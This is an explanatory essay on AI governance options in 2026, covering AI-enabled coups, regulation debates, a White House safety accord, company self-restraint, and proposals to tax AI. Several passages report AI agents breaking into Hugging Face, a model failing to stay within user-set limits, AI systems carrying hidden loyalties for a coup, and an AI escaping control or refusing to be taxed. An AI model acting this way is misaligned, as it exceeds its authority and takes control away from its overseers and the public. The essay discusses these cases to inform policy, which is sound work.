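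The government has good reason to classify a test that would show attackers which hacking techniques work. But if it also hides the standard for suspending or restoring a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it treats companies equally. Winter and Bullock had already said that the Department of War appeared to have used its powers to punish Anthropic in a contract dispute. Anthropic does not claim that the June controls were a reprisal, but it wants Congress or regulators to write down the rules and apply them to every frontier developer.

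A government site might also be less secure than it sounds. The Manhattan Project had armed guards and strict secrecy, yet Klaus Fuchs passed its bomb designs to the Soviet Union. A merged project would give spies fewer places to attack, but a single breach could give them all of the project's secrets.

### Who could use AI to seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to take over a country. They point out that even dictators now need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse to cooperate. AI might eventually do their jobs.

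This undermines Aschenbrenner's argument about command, which relies partly on generals being able to refuse illegal orders. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, each with an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is about 1% (0.8²⁰). If 20 copies of one AI system replace them and all decide alike, the chance that they obey is 80%.

The published summary of Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could build an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in a system that other people trust. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, so leaving superintelligence to a private company would not remove the danger.

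Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several stakeholders. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

A government project could include some of these safeguards. Congress could, for example, insist on independent audits and on access to the same AI that the president uses. But each extra group with access gives spies another target, and merging all the leading companies would leave the government without independent domestic suppliers. Keeping the companies separate would preserve that safeguard, but also the competition that Aschenbrenner wants the state to end. Security rules and a veto with published standards could protect models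 and restrain that competition somewhat without putting every frontier system under one chain of command.

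## Relying on existing law and the companies' own controls

People who would rely on existing law think that bans, licences and government projects would all do more harm than good. They include computer scientists who doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept, free-market think tanks such as the R Street Institute, and the Trump administration. They usually combine three independent arguments: AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt; regulators know too little to write good rules and would end up protecting the largest companies; and a country that restrains its developers will lose to China.

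### How fast AI will spread

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the argument about speed in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They would call electricity "normal" too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Large economic effects come only at the end of that last process, which usually takes decades.

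Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned them around production lines. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours because most users rarely used it.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

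Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control of AI, because organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They don't think a government should restrict people's freedom based on estimates of its probability, which are only forecasters' personal judgments.

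The economic half of the argument has held up well in 2026. In May, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) challenged Kapoor and Narayanan in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, but mainly about AI's dangers. According to their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, he agreed that American growth was ordinary, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, likewise says in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* that the technology is accelerating very fast but that companies will take a while to reorganise around it.

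Narayanan and Kapoor have also questioned some of the year's most striking claims. In May, Google said a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $917. They and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied existing work. They still accepted that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

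"AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", an August essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, draws on two case studies from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). Agents did all the engineering needed to investigate unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. This fits METR's finding about judgment and is compatible with a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, where people still make the most important choices.

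One of the essay's predictions looks less likely to be right. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The prediction could still be right, because donating is not clearly against the donor's own interests, a point they had already made about an earlier test.

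The year's events did more to weaken the safety half of the argument. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can use a new model without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. The company that built the model can too. Kapoor and Narayanan had assumed that risks arise mainly when people put AI to use, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so slow adoption elsewhere in the economy did not protect it.

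The attack doesn't alarm the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan. When Mounk asked him about it in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he called human extinction by AI "a made-up risk" and compared it to an alien invasion. But someone could agree with him about extinction and still want rules for agents that break into other companies.

### What regulators don't know

Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and the technology can change while officials are still drafting a rule. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that regulation will fix its categories too early. If a law treats all AI in insurance as high-risk, for example, it covers both a program that decides claims and one that only reads scanned forms. If a law makes the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for every use, the developer has to foresee uses that nobody has invented yet.

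In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later executive decisions undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the government had succeeded, it would have made everyone less secure in order to keep encryption from criminals.

Licensing could also leave fewer companies in the market. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares the result to the early 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that one worm could infect huge numbers of them. If most products relied on two or three licensed models, a flaw in one model would expose every product built on it. Fewer researchers would also have the deep access to frontier models that safety work requires. These risks are a reason to exempt small developers and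 keep licensing narrow, as Anderljung and Korinek proposed, but they don't show that every rule favours incumbents.

This argument still holds after the 2026 results, and is in one way stronger, because AI's abilities are becoming harder to measure. But developers know less than the argument assumes. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible, and Anthropic's misconfigured tests had begun more than three months before it disclosed the break-ins. If neither side understands the models well, it makes sense to produce more information. Narayanan and Kapoor support several rules that would do this, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

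### The race with China

President Trump made the argument about China when he signed an accord with AI executives in September. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, adding that there would probably be no second place. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that he promised the same day never to stifle AI.

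Trump's argument is hard to reconcile with the argument that AI is a normal technology. If AI takes decades to change an economy, a country that gets a new model six months late loses little. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor cite, has shown that a country's power depends heavily on how well it spreads new technology through its economy. Trump's argument holds only if superintelligence is not a normal technology and gives whoever builds it first a lasting advantage. But if it is that powerful, the case for controlling it is also stronger.

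Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries have much reason to compete by lowering safety standards, because accidents mostly harm the country that allows them. They note that the nuclear arms race had no equivalent in nuclear power. But their analysis excludes military AI, where Trump's argument is most persuasive.

Faster progress makes a lead more valuable. A six-month lead means AI can complete tasks 1.8 times as long if task length doubles every seven months (2^(6/7)), and 2.8 times as long if it doubles every four months (2^(6/4)). So the 2026 results give some support to those who fear falling behind, but they do not show that every safety rule would cause that. Requirements to report incidents or admit auditors would delay development by far less than the year or so that the United States could probably slow down alone.

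### Liability, sector regulators and resilience

If a company has to pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to be careful without an official telling it how. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%. The measure prevents $80 million of damage on average, so a company that would have to pay for the whole accident should buy it. But a company worth $5 billion can't pay more than that. The measure would save it only $40 million on average, which is less than the measure costs, so it would do better financially to take the risk.

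The largest frontier developers are worth much more than $5 billion, so the threat of lawsuits could work well to deter ordinary accidents. It is a poor deterrent for catastrophes that would bankrupt any company, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Existing law is also hard to apply to AI agents. American computer-crime law punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission, but if AI agents break in by themselves, it is unclear who had that intention.

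Narayanan and Kapoor prefer liability to broad precautionary rules, but they accept that victims may struggle to prove what caused their loss. Investigators can often trace a car crash to a faulty part, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media algorithms have done.

For most uses of AI, the camp would rely on the regulators that already oversee medicine, aviation and other fields. Self-driving cars are its best example. Waymo was the most cautious of the main companies and became the market leader, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This shows that safety can be good for business. It also shows the value of a regulator that can revoke a licence, a power that much of this camp would deny to regulators of frontier models.

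Of the alternatives, Narayanan and Kapoor most stress resilience, by which they mean improving society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents whatever their source. Email filters stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Governments could pay experts to find security flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that for years automated tools have found software flaws faster than people could, and that defenders gained from these tools even though anyone could download them.

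They contrast this with extraordinary intervention, which restricts activity before any harm occurs, burdens people not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. Three weeks after they published this, the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 off the market with an order that seems to do all three.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience still depends on government for legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government is bad at providing all of these. In practice, they would support much of what the "prepare now, decide later" camp wants.

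The two camps disagree most about freely downloadable models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour these models because they spread power and help defenders, but admit that the models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They therefore advise governments to encourage such models cautiously and be ready to change course. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but a government that changes course cannot recall models that people have already downloaded.

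### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

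The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

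The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. Their agreement says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. For now it has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common auditor or specify a testing method. One company could therefore hire a much stricter auditor than another, and both could claim to comply.

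Trump said at the time that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. In October he created the Super Intelligence Force instead. An order he signed on the same day as the accord also called for a proposed federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November. On 30 November, Amodei was asking for binding legislation, so at least one signatory does not think the accord is enough.

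### How far companies restrain themselves

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is some of the best evidence for self-regulation. Besides its two-week training pause in August, it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set. No law forced OpenAI to do this, and it presumably gave up revenue.

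But the delay was short, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by late November. OpenAI may well have fixed the fault by then, which is how self-regulation should work, but no American law required it to prove this to a regulator before the release. The pauses also came after an embarrassing public attack, so they are weaker evidence of what a company would do if it alone knew of a danger and a rival was about to overtake it.

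In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If the leading companies are as close as Amodei says, Anthropic may seldom have such a lead. The company has since delayed its next model by at least six weeks, which shows that it can be more cautious than its policy requires. Still, its commitment under the new policy is weakest when competition gives it the most reason to neglect safety.

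Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clear triggers for stricter safeguards but concentrate on preventing accidents. They include little about how companies, cloud providers and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For example, if a model copied itself out of a company's control but failed to improve itself further, each organisation would have to work out its response during the crisis, without knowing what the others intended.

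Mengesha thinks companies will keep neglecting this, because each would pay for its own preparations while everyone shared the benefits. He cites experiments in which players had to contribute to a common fund to avert a disaster. When they did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. AI companies likewise do not know which capabilities are too dangerous.

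He proposes a public registry where companies and agencies would file emergency plans stating what they would do in specified scenarios. A company could forfeit a bond if it failed to act when a trigger in its own plan was met. Companies would still write their own plans, but a public authority would have to run the registry and would need some legal power to collect the bonds.

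## Taxing AI and sharing its gains

If AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, a government that relies on taxing wages could lose most of its revenue as a share of the economy. For example, a 30% tax on labour income raises 18% of output when labour earns 60% of output, but only 3% when labour earns 10%. Output would have to grow sixfold for the tax to raise as much as before, and by then the government might have many more people to support.

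Ramzanali (2026) says in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that about three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. If that revenue fell, AI companies would not make up the shortfall under present law. Ramzanali says OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits, but together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

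### Normal returns and rents

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood work out what could replace taxes on labour. They divide profit into the normal return, which is the minimum investors need to invest, allowing for risk, and economic rent, which is anything above that.

Suppose investors need a return of 8% a year, and one planned data centre would earn 20% while another would earn 9%. If the government takes half of all profit, the first still earns its investors 10%, so they build it. The second would earn them only 4.5%, so they don't. If the government instead takes half of the rent, which is the profit above the 8% investors need, they keep 14% on one and 8.5% on the other, and build both. A tax on rent therefore raises money without discouraging investment, while a tax on the normal return (the first 8%) stops some useful projects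 from being built.

Rent is hard to recognise. If investors put $100 million into each of ten AI companies, and nine fail while the tenth ends up worth $1.1 billion, they have made only 10% overall, even though the winner seems to have earned them an enormous rent. If the government took half of the winner's $1 billion profit, the investors would get back $600 million of the $1 billion they put in, and would be unlikely to try again.

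A cash-flow tax solves this problem in theory. Companies deduct the whole cost of an investment at once but cannot deduct interest, and the government refunds its share of losses. At a rate of 50%, the government would in effect pay $500 million towards the ten companies and collect $550 million from the winner. The investors would put in the other $500 million and also get $550 million, so they would still earn 10%. Korinek and Lockwood note that treating gains and losses alike is difficult in practice.

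### When labour earns little

In what Korinek and Lockwood call Stage 1, AI does more and more of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They describe production with a standard formula:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (including AI systems and robots), L is labour and A is productivity. In competitive markets, the owners of capital receive a share α of output and workers receive the remaining 1 − α. Korinek and Lockwood use the formula to work out what happens to taxes if AI raises α, which the formula itself doesn't predict.

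A government could respond by raising the tax rate on wages, but people would then work less. If ε measures how strongly people respond to the tax, the rate that raises the most money is 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)), and it raises (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)) of output. The results with ε at 0.5, for illustration, are as follows.

| Labour's share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Most it can raise, as a share of output |
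|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

As capital's share of output approaches 100%, the most that any labour tax can raise approaches zero as a share of output. All US taxes now raise about 25% of output, so on these figures a wage tax could not replace them once labour's share fell much below 30%. Revenue in dollars might not fall if AI made the economy much larger. Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to want other sources of revenue anyway, because inequality would probably have grown.

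Their main replacement is a tax on consumption, such as value-added tax (VAT). People who live off capital pay it when they spend. With a consumption tax of 25%, someone with $100 can buy $80 of goods and pay $20 in tax. If she invests the $100 at 5% instead, she will have $105 next year and can buy $84 of goods. That is 5% more than she could buy today, so the tax doesn't reduce her reward for waiting. A 20% tax on her investment income would cut that reward to 4%.

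Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. Someone who owns $1 billion when the tax begins can buy only $800 million of goods with it, whenever she spends it. A government that openly took a fifth of everyone's wealth would face accusations of expropriation, and investors would expect it to do so again.

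If labour earned nothing, a government could in theory set a very high consumption tax, share the proceeds equally and make everyone's consumption nearly equal without discouraging investment. Korinek and Lockwood don't propose this as a practical policy. The United States would need a rate of 37.5% just to raise all its present revenue from consumption, and high rates encourage people to evade the tax or to do for themselves what they would otherwise buy. The resulting waste tends to grow with the square of the rate, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples it.

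Once consumption taxes reach their practical limit, Korinek and Lockwood would accept some tax on the normal return to capital. They would also rely more on taxing rents from things in fixed supply, such as land, radio spectrum, orbital slots and perhaps unique datasets. Their case against taxing normal returns earlier depends on strong assumptions, such as that everyone can borrow freely. They acknowledge that some leading tax economists favour taxing capital income now.

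### Harvesting from AI

Even a consumption tax might eventually fail. In Stage 2, autonomous AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, reinvest most of what the economy produces, leaving little human consumption to tax.

Korinek and Lockwood model this with a single AI that owns all the capital. Each year, the AI spends part of its resources on its own purposes. The government takes a fraction τ of the rest to support people, and the AI reinvests what remains.

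Suppose the AI's capital is worth $100 trillion and would grow by 20% a year after the AI's own spending. If the government takes 20% of the enlarged stock each year, people receive $24 trillion in the first year, but the stock then shrinks by 4% a year. If it takes 4%, they receive $4.8 trillion in the first year, but the stock grows by about 15% a year. After nine years, the lower rate pays people more each year.

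The best rate depends on how patient people are. Korinek and Lockwood assume logarithmic utility, which means that doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare whether they start rich or poor. If people value welfare next year at a fraction β of welfare this year, the best rate is τ = 1 − β. Economists often put β at about 0.96, which gives a rate of 4%. With this kind of utility, the best rate doesn't depend on the AI's productivity, because two effects of faster growth cancel out. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people richer in the future, so they need the extra money less.

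The tax is 4% of the AI's capital, not of its profit. In the example, the stock would have grown by $20 trillion in the first year, and the tax equals 24% of that growth. The 4% rate also depends heavily on the assumption about utility. If people are less willing to trade consumption now for consumption later, the same growth rate implies a tax of about 11%.

The model also assumes that the AI's own welfare counts for nothing, and that the government can make it pay. Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School questions the second assumption in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), a published comment on an earlier draft. He asks why the AI would allow humans to tax it if they are no longer in charge. This seems a decisive objection to the harvesting tax as a way to govern an AI that has escaped human control. But the calculation is still useful to a government or charity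 that controls a very productive AI, because it has to decide how much to pay out each year and how much to reinvest. Korinek and Lockwood also suggest this interpretation.

If humans remain in charge, Weinzierl is less worried than Korinek and Lockwood. He points out that most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, and that slightly slower growth would matter little if AI makes everyone rich. He also thinks taxing the owners of AI would help people accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit not included in the model.

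He is more worried about people who lose their jobs. Korinek and Lockwood's model pays everyone the same amount, in effect a universal basic income. Weinzierl suspects that such payments would do little to keep a society healthy if most people had no work, and suggests subsidising work instead, including meaningful work that is currently unpaid. In the final version of their paper, Korinek and Lockwood cite a result that payments should depend on work only if work has benefits that people don't consider when deciding whether to work, such as friendships or political stability. So the dispute is partly about how large those benefits are, and nobody has observed a rich society in which most adults don't need to work.

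### Half the shares

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would make large AI companies give half their shares to a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. The levy would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI models, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses, such as Google and Microsoft, would have to separate their AI business from the rest.

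A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, so an investor who had owned 10% of it would own 5%. If the company later issued 10 million shares to raise money or pay employees, it would have to give the Treasury another 10 million.

Sen. Bernie Sanders says his proposed fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay more than $1,000 to everyone in America (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average value each year. For a $7 trillion fund, that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. The payment would be yearly, as Fortune (2026) reports. Reason's headline, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, is mistaken, since monthly payments of that size would cost about $4 trillion a year.

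The division is correct, but the fund might not have the cash. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. If they paid out 1% of their value instead of 5%, each American would get about $200.

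The $7 trillion figure is also doubtful because it uses share prices set by investors who did not expect to lose half their shares. The bill would put government representatives on company boards and let them pursue worker welfare, public safety and other goals even when this cost the company money. Investors would presumably pay less for shares in these companies. For private companies, the Treasury could use the price of the most recent share sale, which might be badly out of date after a crash.

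Sanders says the government would not bear the losses if AI companies fell in value. He is right in the sense that it would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the payments would lose them. Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a model, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023.

Under Korinek and Lockwood's theory, a levy on existing shares does little damage to investment if nobody expected it and nobody expects another. Sanders's levy doesn't meet these conditions because it would also apply to new shares and to every new company that passed the threshold. In the earlier example, investors spent $1 billion on ten companies and ended up with one worth $1.1 billion. Sanders's levy would leave them with $550 million. A cash-flow tax at the same rate would also take half of the $1.1 billion, but the government would already have paid half the cost of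 all ten companies.

The threshold also gives owners a strong reason to keep their companies small. A company worth $5 billion would owe nothing if its receipts were $199 million, but would owe shares worth $2.5 billion if they were $201 million. Congress could reduce this incentive by making the government's share rise gradually with a company's size.

Sanders wants the fund to give the public control as well as money. Its seven commissioners would vote its shares, and he hopes they would block decisions that threatened people's jobs or safety. This could give the public real power to restrain frontier developers, but the more the commissioners used it, the less the fund might be able to pay out. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone should readily accept smaller payments in exchange for that power, but someone who supports the bill mainly for the $1,000 has less reason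 to.

### Voluntary gifts and windfall clauses

AI companies have proposed milder versions of public ownership. In April 2026, OpenAI called for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces, according to AP. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since offered 5% of the company and suggested that Anthropic, Google and Meta do the same, Prospect reports. People present when Sanders met Altman told AP that the two still disagreed widely about how large the public's stake should be.

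Sanders's bill would require the companies it covers to give 50% of their shares, ten times the 5% in the other proposal. If every one of those companies gave 5% instead, the fund would be worth $700 billion by Sanders's own valuation. Paying out 5% of the fund each year would give each American about $100 a year.

A voluntary gift of this size would hardly discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood favour public shareholdings as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares pay little, but most people still have jobs and pay taxes on their wages. If AI takes over most work, the shares become very valuable just as revenue from labour taxes collapses. This benefit depends on the fund staying invested in AI. Norway's oil fund, by contrast, spreads its money over thousands of companies so that the country depends less on oil.

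Even Sanders's fund would be too small to replace many wages at today's valuations. US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, so $350 billion would cover about 3% of their pay. The shares would presumably be worth much more if AI displaced most workers, but a fund with only a tenth as many shares might still be far too small to replace lost wages.

Companies could also adopt a windfall clause, a promise to share exceptional profits if they ever make them. A company might promise to give away 20% of any annual profit above $500 billion. If it made $600 billion, it would give away $20 billion. Most of the profit above such a high threshold would probably be rent, so the promise should have little effect on investment today. Companies should also find it easier to make this promise while nobody knows who will win, as Bostrom and colleagues argued about sharing generally.

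A company that promised to share its AI profits might drop the promise after winning the race, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Keeping such a promise, known as a windfall clause, could cost the company hundreds of billions of dollars. A binding contract would help, if courts could still enforce it against a company that rich. Governments shouldn't count on these promises when they plan how to replace lost tax revenue.

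### Taxing tokens, computing and robots

Representative Greg Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 6 August. It would tax tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process and that companies often base their prices on. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was more. The rates would increase as unemployment rose above 5%. A new Work Protection Administration would use the money to fund jobs in house-building, child care and similar work.

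Defining a token is difficult. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who runs the American Action Forum, asks in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* how anyone could identify one when software can divide and rearrange data endlessly. This would be a serious problem for a fixed tax per token, but less so for a tax on the value of tokens, because a company that doubled the size of its tokens would presumably charge twice as much for each. Casar says in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog that he added the tax on revenue to stop companies from gaming the definition.

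Economists more often object that the bill taxes businesses' inputs. Suppose a law firm can check some documents with AI for $100 or by another method for $102. A 3% tax raises the price of AI to $103, so the firm switches. Society uses an extra $2 of resources, and the government collects nothing. When companies don't switch, the tax raises their costs, and Cato Institute (2026) argues that these costs build up as one company sells to another.

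Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax AI services only when consumers buy them and exempt businesses, as VAT effectively does. The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that this is just an ordinary sales tax. He is right, but that is an advantage for a government that already knows how to collect sales taxes.

Supporters of a token tax answer that the present system favours machines. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on AI, as OnLabor notes in summarising an argument by Bill Gates. Suppose a worker costs $100 in wages plus $7.65 in payroll tax, and AI does the same job for $105. The employer saves money by choosing AI, although the worker would have been cheaper without the payroll tax. A 3% tax on AI would raise its price to $108.15, making the worker cheaper again. But the tax would also apply to AI that replaced nobody. Cutting payroll taxes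 would be a more precise remedy, though the government would lose revenue instead of gaining it.

At 2% or 3%, Casar's tax would probably do little harm, but at first it wouldn't pay for many jobs. At 3%, each $10 billion of AI revenue would bring in $300 million, enough for about 5,000 jobs at $60,000 a year. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, the computer scientist Serena Booth defends this design by saying that the tax will raise little if predictions of mass unemployment are wrong, but will already be in place if they are right.

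The bill's trigger for a higher tax needs improvement, however. According to PolicyRisk, it uses U-4, a measure of unemployment that includes people who have given up looking for work. U-4 would also rise in an ordinary recession, so companies could face a higher tax because of a banking crisis unrelated to AI. It might not rise if most people kept their jobs but earned much less. Labour's share of national income would be a better trigger, perhaps combined with unemployment.

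Taxes on computing power and robots look worse. A compute tax can apply to owning AI chips or to using them to train models, and a robot tax might charge an annual fee for each machine. Both make it more expensive for companies to add capital. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save them for Stage 2, when a government may have no better way to tax what AI produces. They make an exception for rents. If a chip designer has few competitors and therefore earns far more than it needs to stay in business, a government can tax the excess without making chips scarcer.

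Ramzanali's list shows how many other options there are. He doesn't recommend any particular one of his 34 taxes, which fall into six groups.

| Group | Number | Examples | What they mostly tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 10 | Electricity tax, emissions tax, property tax | Capital, but also pollution and land |
| Chips | 2 | Computer equipment tax, chip tariff | Capital |
| Data | 3 | Tax on data brokers | Rent, if nobody else can gather the same data |
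| AI companies and products | 10 | Token tax, windfall profits tax, public ownership | Consumption, capital or rent, depending on design |
| Automation | 4 | Robot tax, layoff tax | Employers' decisions to replace workers |
| General taxes | 5 | VAT, capital gains tax, wealth tax | Consumption or capital |

### Taxes meant to change behaviour

Some of these taxes are meant to discourage an activity, so a government should not judge them by how much they raise. An emissions tax on data centres succeeds if companies switch to clean power and pay nothing. Korinek and Lockwood accept taxes on pollution and other harms to third parties even in today's economy.

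It is hard for one tax to both slow AI and raise money. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that a tax that greatly reduces the use of AI will have little left to tax. Suppose businesses spend $500 billion a year on AI. A 10% tax that reduced this to $480 billion would raise $48 billion but hardly slow AI down. A 100% tax that reduced it to $40 billion would nearly stop AI but raise only $40 billion. Casar writes in The American Prospect that he wants his tax both to slow job losses and to fund new jobs. At its starting rates, it would mainly fund new jobs.

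A tax might also steer research towards AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. In separate work, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz find that such a tax can be worthwhile when redistributing income afterwards is costly, but that it stops working once labour has lost most of its value. It is therefore one of the few taxes on AI capital that would be more useful before large job losses than after them.

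In the World Economic Forum's *How governments can halt the rise of unfriendly, unstoppable super-AI*, the economist Wim Naudé proposes making superintelligence safer by taxing whoever builds it at a rate that depends on how friendly it is. A high enough rate would amount to nationalisation, so companies that cut corners would risk losing their product to the state.

Suppose superintelligence would be worth $1 trillion to its owner, and a company has a 60% chance of winning the race to build it if it neglects safety and a 40% chance if it is careful. Without a tax, neglecting safety is worth $600 billion on average and being careful is worth $400 billion. If the government takes 90% of an unfriendly system's value and 20% of a friendly one's, neglecting safety is worth $60 billion and being careful is worth $320 billion.

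This works only if officials can tell which kind of system they have. OpenAI's outside testers could not determine whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and a superintelligence would surely be harder to test. An unfriendly one might also prevent anyone from collecting the tax, and a state that managed to take it over would then have an unfriendly superintelligence. The idea is more promising for weaker models, with a tax rate based on things an auditor can check, such as security and the share of computing power used for safety research.

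Naudé also suggests that governments offer a second prize by promising to buy a system that falls short of the best. In the example, a guaranteed $300 billion for the runner-up would add $120 billion to the value of neglecting safety (a 40% chance of $300 billion) and $180 billion to the value of being careful (a 60% chance). Neglect would still pay better, but its advantage would shrink from $200 billion to $140 billion. The promise would cost the public a great deal and might attract more companies into the race.

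### Companies that move and states that profit

A company can avoid a national tax on AI capital by building its next data centre abroad. Brian Albrecht thinks AI capital is too narrow and mobile a base to raise much money, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Brian Albrecht Cited in Cato Institute Article on AI Tax Proposals*. He also argues that workers end up paying taxes on capital. That is plausible while capital still makes workers more productive, but it would be less plausible in an economy where hardly anyone worked.

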